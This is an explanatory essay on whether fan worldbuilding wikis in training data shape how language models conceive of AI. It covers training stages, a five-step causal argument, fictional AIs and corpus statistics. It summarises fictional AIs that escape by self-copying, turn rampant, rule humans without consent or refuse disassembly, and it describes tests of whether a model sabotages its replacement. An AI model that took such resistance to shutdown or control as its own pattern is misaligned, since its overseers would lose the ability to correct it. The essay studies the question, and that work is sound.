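# Collaborative worldbuilding wikis as training data about what AIs are like

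## Worldbuilding wikis, and how a language model learns from text

Orion's Arm is a science-fiction website on which hundreds of volunteers have spent more than two decades writing an encyclopedia of the next ten thousand years. In 2002 its founder, M. Alan Kazlev, published an entry there called *Archailects*, about a class of AI gods. The entry opens with a data panel like the box beside a Wikipedia article on a country. The panel defines archailects as "Minds greater than the highest transapient level", where a transapient is any mind well above the human, and gives their estimated population as at least 10,000. Their legal status varies by place. An archailect may be "a sovereign god ruling in its own name" or may answer to a higher one. The rest of the entry contains a history, a survey of rival schools of interpretation and a glossary, in which Kazlev defines "AI" broadly as "any non-organic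 sentient being".

A human visitor soon works out that this is fiction, although the page contains no statement that archailects are invented. The only hints are the credits for text and pictures and a "Development Notes" section with the dates of rewrites. Orion's Arm describes itself plainly as a "collective hard science fiction world building endeavor" on a different page, which welcomes newcomers. A scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk, takes each page separately, so the two may not stay together.

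Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gather much of their training text by scraping websites. A model trained on thousands of pages about imaginary AIs might pick up some idea of what an AI is and how one behaves. Since these chatbots introduce themselves as AIs, they might then act on that idea.

### Wikis that invent a world and wikis that document one

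A wiki is a website that its readers write. On Memory Alpha, the largest Star Trek wiki, any fan may edit any article that the administrators have not locked. On a worldbuilding wiki, many volunteers jointly describe an invented world or document one from published fiction. Borretti's *The Best of Orion's Arm* contrasts Memory Alpha and the Star Wars site Wookieepedia, where fans extract facts from existing films and series, with Orion's Arm, which it calls "a wiki without a franchise".

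According to Orion's Arm's *The Early Years*, Kazlev and Donna Malcolm Hirsekorn began in June 2000 with plans for a novel or a television script. By the end of the month the contributors had drifted into inventing empires, technologies and eight thousand years of history, and they eventually dropped the novel. From the start, the "demonizing of AI" in films like *Terminator* and *The Matrix* annoyed Kazlev, who wanted a galaxy where godlike machines rule and ordinary people still have a place. Although the contributors added more danger from 2002, partly because it made for better adventures, the project shows that a wiki full of superhuman AIs need not portray most of them as murderous.

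The other large wiki that invents its own world is the SCP Wiki, which grew out of a horror story posted anonymously on the forum 4chan in 2007. It is about the SCP Foundation, a secret organisation that captures supernatural objects and creatures, and most of its pages are mock-scientific reports on how to contain one of them. By July 2026 the wiki had more than 10,400 such objects. SCP Wiki's *About the SCP Foundation* begins in character, with a mission statement addressed to new recruits, and only further down describes the site as "a collaborative speculative fiction website". Even that sentence stays partly in character, ending with the claim that the Foundation hides its captives from the public, "or so it may appear". SCP Wiki's *Guide For Reading* tells newcomers that the site has "no canon or central storyline", so two reports about artificial minds can contradict each other without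 either being the official version.

The wikis that document published fiction are larger. Memory Alpha, which fans started in November 2003, had 63,819 articles in late 2025. Wookieepedia had over 220,000 by September 2026. Both are on Fandom, a commercial host for fan wikis. Similar sites cover the video-game series *Halo* and many other works.

The larger franchise wikis are written in the same in-universe voice as Orion's Arm. In *Writing about Harry Potter*, the philosopher Louis Rouillé (2024) explains that a writer can look at a fictional character from the vantage point of the character's own universe or from the real world, and he applies this distinction to fan encyclopedias. In-universe text keeps to the first vantage point, treating the invented world as real and never reminding the reader that it is fiction. This is a written rule on the franchise wikis. Under Memory Alpha's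 point-of-view policy, *POV*, editors should write as if the thing described "actually existed or occurred, exactly like in a normal encyclopedia". They should write that Spock was a half-Human, half-Vulcan science officer, not that he is a famous character from a television series. Wookieepedia's rule is stricter, and its in-universe articles may not mention actors or even the words "Star Wars".

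Memory Alpha's editors label articles about real things, such as actors, episodes and books, but not in-universe articles, which are the default. Someone who reads an in-universe article out of context therefore sees no label marking it as fiction. Citations and background notes are written outside the in-universe voice and often reveal that the subject is fictional. An episode title in brackets, for example, is a strong clue. How many of these clues reach a training set depends on how whoever runs the scraper cleans the page.

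The difference between the two sorts of wiki probably affects what a model learns, although this is an inference and not a measured result. Text collected from the whole web includes reviews, cast lists and news stories that treat Star Trek as a television franchise, so it contains plenty of evidence that Spock is made up. Far fewer outsiders write about the archailects of Orion's Arm, but some do. Contributors to TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues storytelling devices, for example, describe the archailects as mostly "benevolent and very protective of their citizens" and state that the setting is collaborative fiction. Because other sites repeat its material in this way, a developer who removed Orion's Arm from a training set would still leave some of its content behind. Wikis that invent their own worlds also add new portrayals of AI, whereas franchise wikis mostly repeat those in existing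 films and games.

The wikis' licences also vary. The SCP Wiki and Wookieepedia use the same Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. Orion's Arm began with a non-commercial Creative Commons licence and later replaced it with its own terms, so the common description of wiki fiction as free to reuse is less accurate for Orion's Arm.

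### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Memory Alpha's policy happens to supply a good example, in a sentence it offers editors as a pattern for the past tense: "Penguins were waterfowl indigenous to Earth until at least the 21st century." During training the model receives the words up to "to" and spreads its probability over the possible continuations. The training program then checks how much of that probability fell on the actual next word, "Earth", and computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that number. If the model gave "Earth" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The program then nudges the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output,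 in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T the whole objective is to minimise

−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

This formula has no term for whether a sentence is true. The same list of examples includes a statement that the Andorians, a Star Trek species, were founding members of the United Federation of Planets, and training works exactly the same way on that sentence as on the one about penguins.

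A model trained on a Star Trek wiki need not end up believing in Andorians, because recognising that a page belongs to Star Trek also helps it predict the text. After "Andorians", the word "Starfleet" becomes much more likely and "NATO" much less likely. Keeping track of the fictional world lowers the model's loss, so training encourages it to learn which setting a wiki's claims belong to as well as the claims themselves. Experiments are needed to show how reliably it keeps the two connected.

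Developers train a model in stages.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict text from a very large collection, often trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given "Archailects are", it might continue in the style of an encyclopedia. Given "What are you?", it might produce another question, as if the first came from a questionnaire, or a line of dialogue from a ghost story. It has no settled character because many different people wrote its training text.

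Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the developer chooses the text more carefully and favours higher quality. A company that wants a model to be better at mathematics might raise the share of worked solutions. It could raise the share of stories about AI systems in the same way.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Typically the developer first trains the model on sample conversations that show how the assistant should answer, then scores answers the model generates and adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more probable. The reply to "What are you?" is now something like "I'm an AI assistant", usually with the company's name. The character that gives this reply is the assistant persona. The model still computes probabilities for the next token, using parameters set mostly during pretraining.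 Theorists disagree about how much of the persona post-training creates and how much it selects from characters the base model could already play.

That disagreement matters a lot for the wikis. The assistant describes itself with the word "AI", and the model's training data may have included that word in news stories, research papers, films, company websites and Kazlev's glossary.

### What self-conception means here

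"Self-conception" in what follows stands for three things that a researcher can measure.

Researchers can test what a model says about itself by asking an assistant whether it would object to being shut down, repeating the question in many wordings and counting the answers. They can test what the model predicts an AI would do by giving it the start of a story, in which an AI system learns that engineers will replace it in the morning, and seeing how the model continues. They can also test what the model does when someone addresses it as an AI and gives it a task. A typical test of this third kind puts the model in a simulated office, lets it come across an email about its own replacement, and records whether it carries on with its work or interferes.

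A result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others, because a model's results can differ between them. Its answers might express no objection to being shut down while its stories still show AIs resisting, since its training data includes many such stories and a good predictor should be able to continue them. It might also describe itself modestly and then behave badly in the simulated office.

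A model can have a self-conception in this sense without being conscious, just as a chess program can have an opening repertoire without experiencing anything.

### The five links in the worry

For a page like *Archailects* to change how an assistant behaves, five things have to be true.

1. The text is in the training data. Researchers can check this directly where a developer has published the dataset, by counting pages from a given site. Most leading developers do not publish theirs, so for the best-known models the evidence is indirect.

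2. The model learns the text as information about AIs. It might instead learn it only as information about Orion's Arm, a place with its own calendar and vocabulary. The evidence here comes from controlled training experiments, in which researchers add text about AIs, or take it away, and then test what the model expects of AIs in general.

3. The model applies what it has learned to itself. A chatbot that summarises emails has little in common with a mind the size of a solar system except the label, and the label may or may not be enough. Theories of persona bear on this link. So do fine-tuning experiments, which train an existing model further on written descriptions of an AI and then check whether it behaves as described without any reminder in the prompt.

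4. The effect survives post-training. Developers spend much effort on giving the assistant a particular character, and this could wash out whatever the base model expected of AIs, or leave it in place under a polite surface. To find out, researchers have to measure the same effect before and after post-training.

5. The effect changes behaviour that matters. A chatbot that compares itself to a genie now and then is a curiosity. One that sabotages its replacement is a safety problem. The relevant evidence is from tests in which a model can take harmful actions, and from observation of models that the public already uses.

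The second link does not require the model to mistake fiction for fact. Borretti has read Orion's Arm on and off since about 2009 and knows it is fiction, but still calls it "a huge influence on how I view the future". Similarly, a model could correctly classify archailects as science fiction and still become more likely to predict that powerful AIs will rule over people, kindly or otherwise. A notice at the top of the page saying "this is fiction" would do little to prevent that influence.

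It is easy to overestimate the chance that a chain of this length holds. If each link has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has only about a one in three chance. But each link can also be partly true, and a small shift in what a base model expects could matter in a system that a billion people use.

Researchers have so far tested the links separately, with different models and different texts. The experiments on self-application, for instance, mostly use documents machine-written for the purpose, which are shorter, more repetitive and more pointed than anything on a fan wiki. A strong effect from those documents shows that the mechanism can work, but not whether a few thousand pages of Orion's Arm among trillions of other tokens are enough to trigger it. No published experiment appears to have isolated wiki text to test this.

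## What the wikis say about AI minds

Wiki contributors disagree widely about what AI minds are like, as eight entries show. Three are from Orion's Arm and cover the archailects, the ladder of mind levels and the ways AI rulers treat ordinary people. Two are from the SCP Wiki, one about a captive computer and the other about the Foundation's own AI staff. The other three are about Data in *Star Trek*, droids in *Star Wars* and rampancy, a kind of madness in *Halo*.

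This small sample was chosen for contrast rather than balance, so it cannot show whether kind AIs outnumber murderous ones across the wikis. A close reading can show which claims about AIs these pages contain and how plainly those claims are worded, but not what a model learns from the pages.

### Orion's Arm

In Orion's Arm's *Singularity Levels*, Kazlev ranks minds by level, with ordinary people, whether flesh or software, below the first. A mind at the first level, SI:1, thinks thousands of times faster than they do and solves problems in physics or economics that no human can. An SI:2 mind is as far above SI:1 as SI:1 is above a human. At SI:6, the highest known level, a mind fills thousands of planet-sized computers and can create universes. Minds at SI:4 and above are called archailects, or gods. Each level brings results "completely inconceivable, even unpredictable" to everyone below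 it. People cannot check a god's level, and much of what they know about the matter "must be taken on faith" from superhuman informants.

Kazlev leaves the gods' aims open. Many of them run empires full of ordinary citizens, and the archailects entry at Orion's Arm suggests several possible reasons. They may have artistic purposes, be fond of people, want a supply of new archailects, or see running an empire as a kind of gardening. In the fiction, popular writers compare the archailects to Homer's gods, who sometimes help people and sometimes torment them, but many philosophers dismiss the comparison as superstition.

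The fullest account of how these rulers treat people is the Orion's Arm article *Political Science of Higher Toposophic Minds*, which Ryan B rewrote in 2023 from an older article by Anders Sandberg. It sorts superhuman minds by how much effort they spend on ordinary minds and whether they are benevolent or hostile to them.

- Patrons are benevolent and active. They maintain near-utopias in which quintillions of people live.
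- Stewards are benevolent but hands-off. They guard their people against outside threats and leave them more political and financial power, at slightly greater risk.
- Solipsists count as hostile because they take no care. They do not hunt people down, but one of their construction projects may destroy a settlement without warning.
- Ahumans treat people as an infection. The automatic defences of their territories purge or absorb anyone who enters.

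Ryan B hedges nearly all of this. The Patrons' generosity uses a "negligible fraction" of their resources, and whether they respect people or merely find them decorative is "ultimately unknown". Even the Ahumans, who have occasionally killed people by the billion, have made no concerted effort to exterminate anyone outside their own territory, and charitable observers compare their behaviour to pest control.

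The benevolent gods can also be alarming. Ryan B's examples of Stewards include the Caretaker Gods. The oldest and best known of these is GAIA, the mind that rules Earth, according to the Orion's Arm entry on lesser archailects. In the site's glossary, GAIA saved most of Earth's living things from swarms of tiny machines, then decided that all humans except a few helpers had to leave so that nature could recover. Several billion survivors went into exile in crowded ships. A model that based its idea of a good AI on the kind gods of Orion's Arm would be imitating rulers who do not need anyone's consent.

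In Orion's Arm, nobody can realistically shut down a ruling AI, a fact that began as a rule for writers. Under the policy in *Intertoposophic Conflict*, contributors do not have lower minds deliberately fight higher ones and win, except under "nearly miraculous circumstances". The in-universe version of *Intertoposophic Conflict* presents the same rule as history, saying there have "never been any confirmed reports" of lower minds overwhelming a whole community of higher ones. A reader who sees only the in-universe version cannot tell that it follows from an editorial decision.

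Fernando Pena D'Andrea's Orion's Arm primer, *Toposophic Levels and Mental Abilities*, describes lower-level "subservient" programs that search data, run households and provide friendship. Owners often upgrade these programs to human level, which gives them legal rights. Other AIs aren't made for a particular job. Todd Drashner's summary in the wiki's *Knowledge and Information* says that AIs often come into the world much as humans do, "with no set task or future in mind". AIs don't necessarily aim to rise to a higher level either. Personal identity often doesn't survive the change, and contributors to Orion's Arm write that most beings who care about keeping theirs are wary of it.

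### The SCP Foundation

SCP-079 is a home computer from 1978. A student wrote a self-improving program on it in 1981, lost interest and left it plugged in in a garage. Its file, *SCP-079*, credited to an unknown author, follows the format of most pages on the SCP Wiki. It opens with an item number and an object class ("Euclid", the middle of the three main grades of containment difficulty). The special containment procedures come next, so a reader learns how to keep the object locked up before learning what it is. The description follows, then dated addenda and interview logs. Black bars hide names and places, as in a declassified document.

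This format describes every subject from the Foundation's point of view. The subject is an object the Foundation already holds, and its wishes appear mainly as hazards for staff to manage. The layout is also so regular that a reader would easily recognise it in a chatbot's output.

The guards may not connect the computer SCP-079 to a phone line, a network or a wall socket, because in 1988 it tried to send itself by modem to a supercomputer. It can hold a conversation but is "very rude and hateful in tone". At first its memory reaches back only a day, but it always remembers that it wants to escape. It also always remembers SCP-682, a captive it once shared a room with for 43 minutes, and often asks to speak to it again. In January 2006 a senior official orders the staff to burn the computer as a precaution, but a colleague cancels the order the next day for the sake of research. After the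 staff give it more memory, SCP-079 apparently invents a better way to compress what it knows, which extends its recall from 29 hours to about 35. The file then includes a warning about a runaway "singularity" effect.

The file includes escape by self-transfer, self-improvement and hatred of the people in charge, all in a few hundred words. But in the interviews, when SCP-079 asks why it is in prison, the researcher answers that it is not in prison, only "in study". SCP-079 calls this a lie, and most readers will agree. A learner could conclude from the file that AIs want to escape, or that the people who hold them are dishonest with them.

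The Foundation also employs AIs, which SCP Wiki's *What Is This?* introduces as "artificially intelligent conscripts". In the page's invented chronology, their division's first task, in 1989, is to reverse-engineer SCP-079. The conscripts obey "standard principles", hardwired laws that the page credits to Isaac Asimov, whose stories made rules of robot behaviour famous. They also have "personality drivers", which let empathy and curiosity develop. These traits make the AIs "easier to both work with and control", though no better at clerical work.

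The Foundation treats these AIs harshly. Glacon, a logic system assigned to a server farm, becomes unproductive after another AI, Mnemosyne, is lost in a 1997 battle, so the division removes Glacon's personality. Managers refuse to post a successor named Grape because they regard AIs with that much awareness as liabilities. An android called HatBot tries to harm staff in 2007 and vanishes. Nine years later, three other AIs catch it, in a unit nicknamed "Skynet" after the murderous computer in *Terminator*. An AI called Alexandra takes over routine office work at one site, and staff productivity rises by 32%. The page advises writers that these AIs "are in fact people", even though the Foundation's ethics committee does not recognise them.

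One fan's draft on the SCP Sandbox, a site for unfinished pages, turns SCP-079 into a staff AI that has access to the Foundation's systems and whose "satisfaction" is checked weekly.

### Data, droids and rampancy

Data, an android officer in *Star Trek*, wants to become more human. Memory Alpha's long entry on him covers his failed jokes, his cat and the chip that gives him emotions in 2371. At first the chip overwhelms him and he freezes with terror, but he later learns to switch it off. He normally follows orders, but when a researcher named Maddox obtains an order in 2365 to take him apart for study, Data refuses and resigns. Captain Louvois, the legal officer who hears the case, first rules that he is Starfleet's property, saying "Data is a toaster." Data's captain, Picard, replies that copying him for forced labour would create a race of slaves, and Louvois then rules that Data is not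 property and may choose for himself. Data still declines the procedure but offers to help Maddox in other ways.

The ruling is narrower than many fans remember. A note by Memory Alpha's editors calls it "relatively ambiguous" because it left open whether Data was a sentient being under the law. *The Legal Standing of New Life*, an article on the official *Star Trek* site, likewise reports that the presiding officer considered herself unqualified to decide whether Data is a person. Shutdown comes up in two other forms in the entry. Soon after his reactivation, Data considers shutting himself down and starting over because his developing mind is at risk of failing, and he later tells a friend that he had considered suicide. In 2379 he dies to save his crew. The villain is his brother Lore, an earlier model who impersonates him and tries to seize the ship.

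In *Star Wars*, people own most robots. According to Wookieepedia's *Droid*, droids are "usually completely obedient", and most have hard-coded limits against harming living beings, although manufacturers leave these limits out of security and assassin droids. Droids that gather experience can develop personalities, make friends and feel happiness or pain, and most owners regularly wipe their droids' memories to prevent this. Archivum's *Memory wipe*, on another *Star Wars* wiki, adds that the Galactic Empire used frequent wipes to keep droids docile. Under the invented laws in Archivum's *Droid Statutes*, a droid caught without a restraining bolt gets a memory wipe and its owner pays a small fine.

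Wookieepedia's editors also record that the Empire treats droids as property, the Rebel Alliance treats them as sentient beings, and droids themselves sometimes revolt or campaign for their rights. The entry does not settle whether droids feel. It opens with a droid telling a soldier that it has always wanted human feelings but does not have them, yet the editors write below that droids feel sadness and fear for their own existence. At the bottom, outside the fiction, they report that *Star Wars* creator George Lucas considered droids his favourite characters but thought they had no soul.

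Of the three, *Halo* has the bleakest account of AI minds. Halopedia, an independent wiki about the video games, defines rampancy as a "terminal state" in which an AI breaks the constraints in its programming. Traditionally, the AI also comes to want godlike power and despise its makers. Nobody can restore it, so its makers must destroy it before it does harm. The human-made AIs most at risk are the "smart" ones, which are modelled on human brains and last about seven years. Halopedia's *Smart AI* attributes their decline and death to the tangle of mental connections that grows as they think. Before the decline, a smart AI may be a loyal companion with traces of a human past. One remembers a brush passing through hair. An older version of Halopedia's *Artificial intelligence* describes a spoken code phrase that overrides some of these AIs, although one of them later regains control of himself.

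| | What it wants | Obedience | Shutdown | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archailects | Unknown to lower minds | People usually live under their rule | Almost beyond human power | One mind may run on many linked computers |
| SCP-079 | To escape | Hostile to its keepers | One official orders it, another cancels it | Tries to move itself to a supercomputer |
| Foundation's AI staff | Varies with the AI | Hardwired principles, which sometimes fail | Managers retire AIs and sometimes revive them | Designers build new AIs on older platforms |
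| Data | To become more human | Obeys by choice and can refuse | Considers it himself when young | Picard compares forced copying to slavery |
| Droids | Mostly to serve | Usually complete | Owners deactivate and repair them | Factories mass-produce them |
| *Halo* AIs | To serve, or godlike power once rampant | Constrained until rampancy | The only remedy for rampancy | Cortana, the best-known one, sends out copies of herself |

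Most of the AIs in this sample are helpful or at worst indifferent, though HatBot, Lore, the rampant AIs and the Ahumans are villains. The pages give AIs feelings far more consistently than they make them villains. SCP-079 hates, the conscripts form friendships and hold grudges, droids fear for their existence, and Data cries over his cat. A model that drew one general lesson from these pages would more likely learn that AIs have feelings than that they are evil.

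The sample has very few AIs that could resist human control but calmly accept correction. Droids obey because their owners wipe their memories and fit them with restraining bolts, conscripts obey because engineers hardwired them to, and the archailects don't answer to less powerful beings. Data comes closest, but in his most famous story he refuses to let a researcher take him apart.

### The encyclopedic form

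An encyclopedia makes general statements about AIs, while a novel shows one AI doing one thing and leaves the reader to work out whether others would do the same. Halopedia's *Artificial intelligence* opens by defining an AI as "an artificial construct that exhibits intelligence" similar or superior to that of a living being, and nothing in this definition is specific to *Halo*. A box above it directs the reader to the English Wikipedia for more information "on this subject", as if the two articles had the same subject. The fictional world first appears in the article's second sentence, where an ancient alien race called the Forerunners uses the technology.

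Editors of such definitions tend to drop the hedges in their sources. The *Halo* wiki on Fandom, in its entry *Rampancy*, calls the condition, which is fatal to the AI, an "unavoidable flaw" of the more advanced smart AIs. In a discussion on Halopedia, an editor objected to that sort of wording and quoted the novel *The Cole Protocol*, in which rampancy is statistically likely after seven years but not inevitable. *Halo* took the word from the older *Marathon* games, where rampancy is dangerous but survivable. Contributors to the Marathon Wiki describe a possible final stage in which a rampant AI becomes stable and gains something like true self-awareness.

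These wikis give few reminders that the text is fiction, and some of those exist only as formatting. The Orion's Arm glossary italicizes terms original to the setting. It lists "ahuman", an AI hostile or indifferent to people, alongside "astronomical unit", which it defines with the correct distance from the Earth to the Sun. A scraper that saves plain text loses the italics that separate the invented terms from the real ones. Memory Alpha's notes on the real world can similarly become hard to tell apart from the fiction. A passage on which hand Data uses for painting includes the sentence "Brent Spiner is left-handed" without mentioning that Spiner is the actor who plays Data.

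Fandom sometimes adds text that identifies a character as fictional. A box of quick answers near the top of Memory Alpha's entry on Data introduces him as "a character in Star Trek", which the article's opening sentence does not do. The other three answers in the box are written in the in-universe voice.

Orion's Arm goes furthest in hiding that it is fiction, because its contributors have written a fictional account of the encyclopedia itself. In *Encyclopaedia Galactica, The*, Selden Ball and Steve Bowers describe a reference work whose articles come from leading experts and whose accuracy superhuman minds have checked. They then tell the reader, "You are currently reading one of the freely distributed, static versions". On most websites, readers would look to a page about the site to learn that it is fiction, but this one presents the contents as accurate.

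Real science makes the fiction more convincing. D'Andrea's primer on mind levels reports that researchers first read a non-thinking mind's memories in the year 985 of a future calendar. A few paragraphs later, it explains in the same tone that chickens give different alarm calls for hawks and foxes, which is true. A model trained on plenty of other text about chickens could learn to tell which statement is true, but little in the primer would help it do so.

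The wikis also repeat claims, partly because of their software. Pages on Orion's Arm end with a list of linked entries and a short summary of each, so Kazlev's definition of an archailect as any mind "of the Fourth Toposophic or higher" appears on both the archailects page and the page on mind levels. The claim that lower minds cannot understand higher ones appears almost everywhere. On Orion's Arm, *Singularity* includes it in two of the word's three definitions, and *Maximum Toposophic Level* describes at least six levels, "each incomprehensible to the beings in the levels below". A model trained on the site would see this claim dozens of times in slightly different words, which teaches a general rule better than repeating one sentence would.

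Fans then copy the text to other sites. Vast Empire's *Droid*, on a *Star Wars* fan club's wiki, says at the start that it was "lifted" "wholesale" from Wookieepedia. Nearly the same sentences about droids doing work too menial or dangerous for others appear on the Great Multiverse Wiki, where a contributor has moved them into an unrelated universe. The description of SCP-079 recurs almost word for word on the SCP - Containment Breach Wiki, which documents a video game. How many of these copies remain in training data depends on how developers remove duplicates.

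The encyclopedic voice leaves room for doubt, though usually from inside the story. In Orion's Arm's *Discwuzitian Diaries*, a clan of invented cynics annotates the encyclopedia. On the entry about AI, one remarks that such capable beings must surely have ended war and famine by now, then notices that they have not. Another answers the claim that AIs are often made like humans, with no set future, by saying that humans usually arrive with their futures already planned. These comments challenge the idea that AI rulers are wise and kind without suggesting that the rulers are imaginary.

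### One passage, claim by claim

The last seven sentences of the definition section in Wookieepedia's *Droid* show how quickly an entry can move between kinds of statement. They contain eleven claims, paraphrased here.

| Claim | What it is about |
|---|---|
| 1. Droids usually obey their owners completely. | AIs in general |
| 2. Droids are usually precise. | AIs in general |
| 3. Unlike simpler machines, droids can develop personalities through experience. | AIs in general |
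| 4. Droids can form friendships. | AIs in general |
| 5. Droids can feel happiness, pain and sadness. | AIs in general |
| 6. Most owners regularly wipe their droids' memories. | An invented society |
| 7. Owners do this to prevent personalities and feelings. | An invented society |
| 8. A wipe sometimes leaves vague memories behind. | AIs in general |
| 9. Some droids gain their freedom. | An invented society |
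| 10. Movements for droid rights exist throughout the galaxy. | An invented society |
| 11. The droid L3-37 believes strongly in equal rights. | One named character |

Six of the eleven claims are about AIs in general, but only if "droid" counts as a word for AI. The entry's first sentence supports that reading by defining droids as mechanical beings with artificial intelligence. Someone else could reasonably classify all eleven as claims about the *Star Wars* galaxy. A model trained on the entry could also learn them either way, and not necessarily the same way for every claim.

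A claim passes a rough test if it no longer sounds like Star Wars when "AI" replaces "droid". Claims 1 to 5 pass easily and could appear in a newspaper column about chatbots. Claim 6 also passes, although it describes what owners do. It might even seem to apply to a chatbot that starts most conversations with no memory of earlier ones. Claim 11 fails because of the name.

Almost every sentence in Memory Alpha's entry on Data is about one android, including the length of his legs (87.2 centimetres), so a model would have to generalise from him to other AIs by analogy. Kazlev's entry on mind levels is mostly about whole classes of minds. If a model's idea of AIs comes mainly from general statements, a short page of definitions could influence it more than a much longer biography.

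Even if a model clearly held one of these beliefs, it would be hard to trace the belief to a wiki. Orion's Arm's *Acknowledgements* credits the novelist Iain M. Banks for the idea of benign rule by AIs. It credits Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, for the levels of mind, and adds that the project would never have existed without him. It also lists Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence as a real prospect. A model that expects advanced AI to be beyond human understanding could have learned that from Orion's Arm, from the novels behind it or from the non-fiction that inspired both.

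## How much wiki fiction is in training data

The presence of fan-wiki text in training data is the easiest of the five links to check, because several large text collections are public. Fandom is one of the biggest sites on the web, yet all of its text would make up only about 0.05% of a large modern training set.

### What the open collections contain

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages, updated roughly monthly. In its table of domains for December 2025, fandom.com ranks fifth, behind Blogspot, Wikipedia, WordPress.org and Google. The crawler captured 1.45 million Fandom pages, which is 0.067% of the total and about a third as many as it took from Wikipedia. Fandom has more pages than this, because the crawler limits its visits to popular sites to avoid overloading them.

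The SCP Wiki does not have its own line in the table because it is hosted on Wikidot, which ranks 44th with about 449,000 pages, or 0.021% of the crawl. That figure is only an upper limit for the SCP Wiki, since Wikidot hosts thousands of other sites. If the crawl had captured each of the wiki's roughly 10,400 objects exactly once, they would make up about 0.0005% of it. Orion's Arm has its own domain, which is not among the 300 largest.

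Nobody appears to have published a count of SCP or Orion's Arm pages in a training corpus, although the tools exist. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) released the web addresses in three training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, also offers a searchable index of the April 2026 crawl, with about 2.19 billion pages. A short query could count the pages from either site.

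The best-documented collection of wikis is part of the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte set of openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, downloaded about 330,000 wikis from WikiTeam, volunteers who archive wikis that the Wikimedia Foundation does not run. The raw text came to 437.5 gigabytes. They removed non-English text, toxic passages, very short pages, near-duplicates and wikis that seemed to consist largely of copied song lyrics or transcripts, which left 13.7 gigabytes, about 3% of the original.

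Kandpal and colleagues then used the Common Pile to train two language models called Comma. The trillion-token version trained on the cleaned wikis four times, for a total of 13.7 billion tokens, or 1.37% of the main training mix. Wikipedia and its sister projects made up 8.6%. Training ended with a "cool-down", a short stage similar to midtraining that used selected high-quality text. In that stage, the share from Wikipedia and its sister projects rose to about 15%, and the mix included none of the other wikis.

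Kandpal and colleagues chose wikis by licence, not subject, so that 1.37% is not all fiction. The figure probably leaves out the SCP Wiki and Orion's Arm, the two wikis that invent their own worlds. Kandpal and colleagues describe WikiTeam's archives as covering sites that run on Wikipedia's software, which the SCP Wiki does not use. The licence of Orion's Arm rules it out, because the Common Pile accepts only licences that permit reuse for any purpose, including commercial use. Some SCP pages may still have entered through another part of the collection, which takes ordinary web pages that carry a Creative Commons notice.

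A third collection, *Fanatic Fandom* (KaraKaraWitch, 2024), covers only Fandom. In early 2024 the developer KaraKaraWitch set out to download every public wiki on the site with at least five pages. KaraKaraWitch removed wikis about the gaming platform Roblox, roughly 15% of the material, because so many of their pages were low quality. The finished dataset has about 7.43 billion tokens, mostly in English. It is the most useful of the three for estimating how much Fandom text a model could have been trained on, although it too includes many pages about cooking shows and football games.

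### From the crawl to the training set

A page in Common Crawl has to pass through several stages before a model trains on it, and developers run these stages differently.

Most developers do not select text by licence, so licences affect what goes into training data less than the Common Pile suggests. Several popular web datasets have an open licence, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that it covers only the collection, and that whoever wrote each page keeps the copyright in it. The terms on Orion's Arm would keep it out of very few training sets.

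A website can also ask crawlers to stay away, usually through a file called robots.txt. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, found such a file on only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains it serves. Of those files, 7.8% asked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay away. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a test in which most AI companies obeyed the file but some crawlers, including Meta's, ignored it. A site that starts blocking crawlers today is still in older archives. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a training set built from crawls going back to 2013.

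Deduplication removes repeated text, which is common because successive crawls often capture the same page. Li and colleagues started with 184.9 billion documents and had 41.4 billion left after deleting exact copies. Near-copies are harder to detect. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive words). Changing one word alters up to 20 of these runs, so five well-spaced changes in a 1,000-word article can bring the overlap just below 90%. This test would probably catch the fan club's wholesale copy of Wookieepedia's droid entry, but it could easily miss the reworked version on the Great Multiverse Wiki.

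Quality filters probably have the largest effect on fan wikis. A developer trains a small model to score each page and keeps the highest-scoring pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages by educational value, while DCLM scores them by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The paper found that such filters also change the mix of topics, even though nobody designed them to. FineWeb-Edu's topic mix resembled one that favours science, history and health and was tuned for a well-known exam-style benchmark.

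Some evidence suggests that the educational filter disproportionately removes writing about entertainment. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compares a model trained on FineWeb, a general web dataset, with one trained on its educational subset. On Wikipedia articles about the arts and entertainment, the educational model had a perplexity of 19.0, compared with 13.7 for the general model, which means it predicted the text less well. It also did worse on games and mass media, but better on scientific papers. This is only indirect evidence about fan wikis, because the test used Wikipedia articles and nobody counted the Fandom pages that each filter removed.

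DCLM's filter keeps a lot of entertainment text. *Olmix* (2026) reports 442 billion tokens of DCLM text about entertainment, 365 billion about literature and 230 billion about games. A wiki page about droids may therefore be likely to end up in one model's training data and unlikely to end up in another's, even if both developers started from the same crawl.

Developers also decide how often the pages they keep appear in training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly published model, describes sorting text by topic and quality, choosing how heavily to draw on each group, and repeating the better text. In the developers' tests, this method gave better results than discarding everything below a quality cut-off. It might repeat a well-written fan encyclopedia and leave out a page of one-line character notes. A developer could also remove text about AI on purpose, as Tice and colleagues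 did with a keyword filter for a pretraining experiment.

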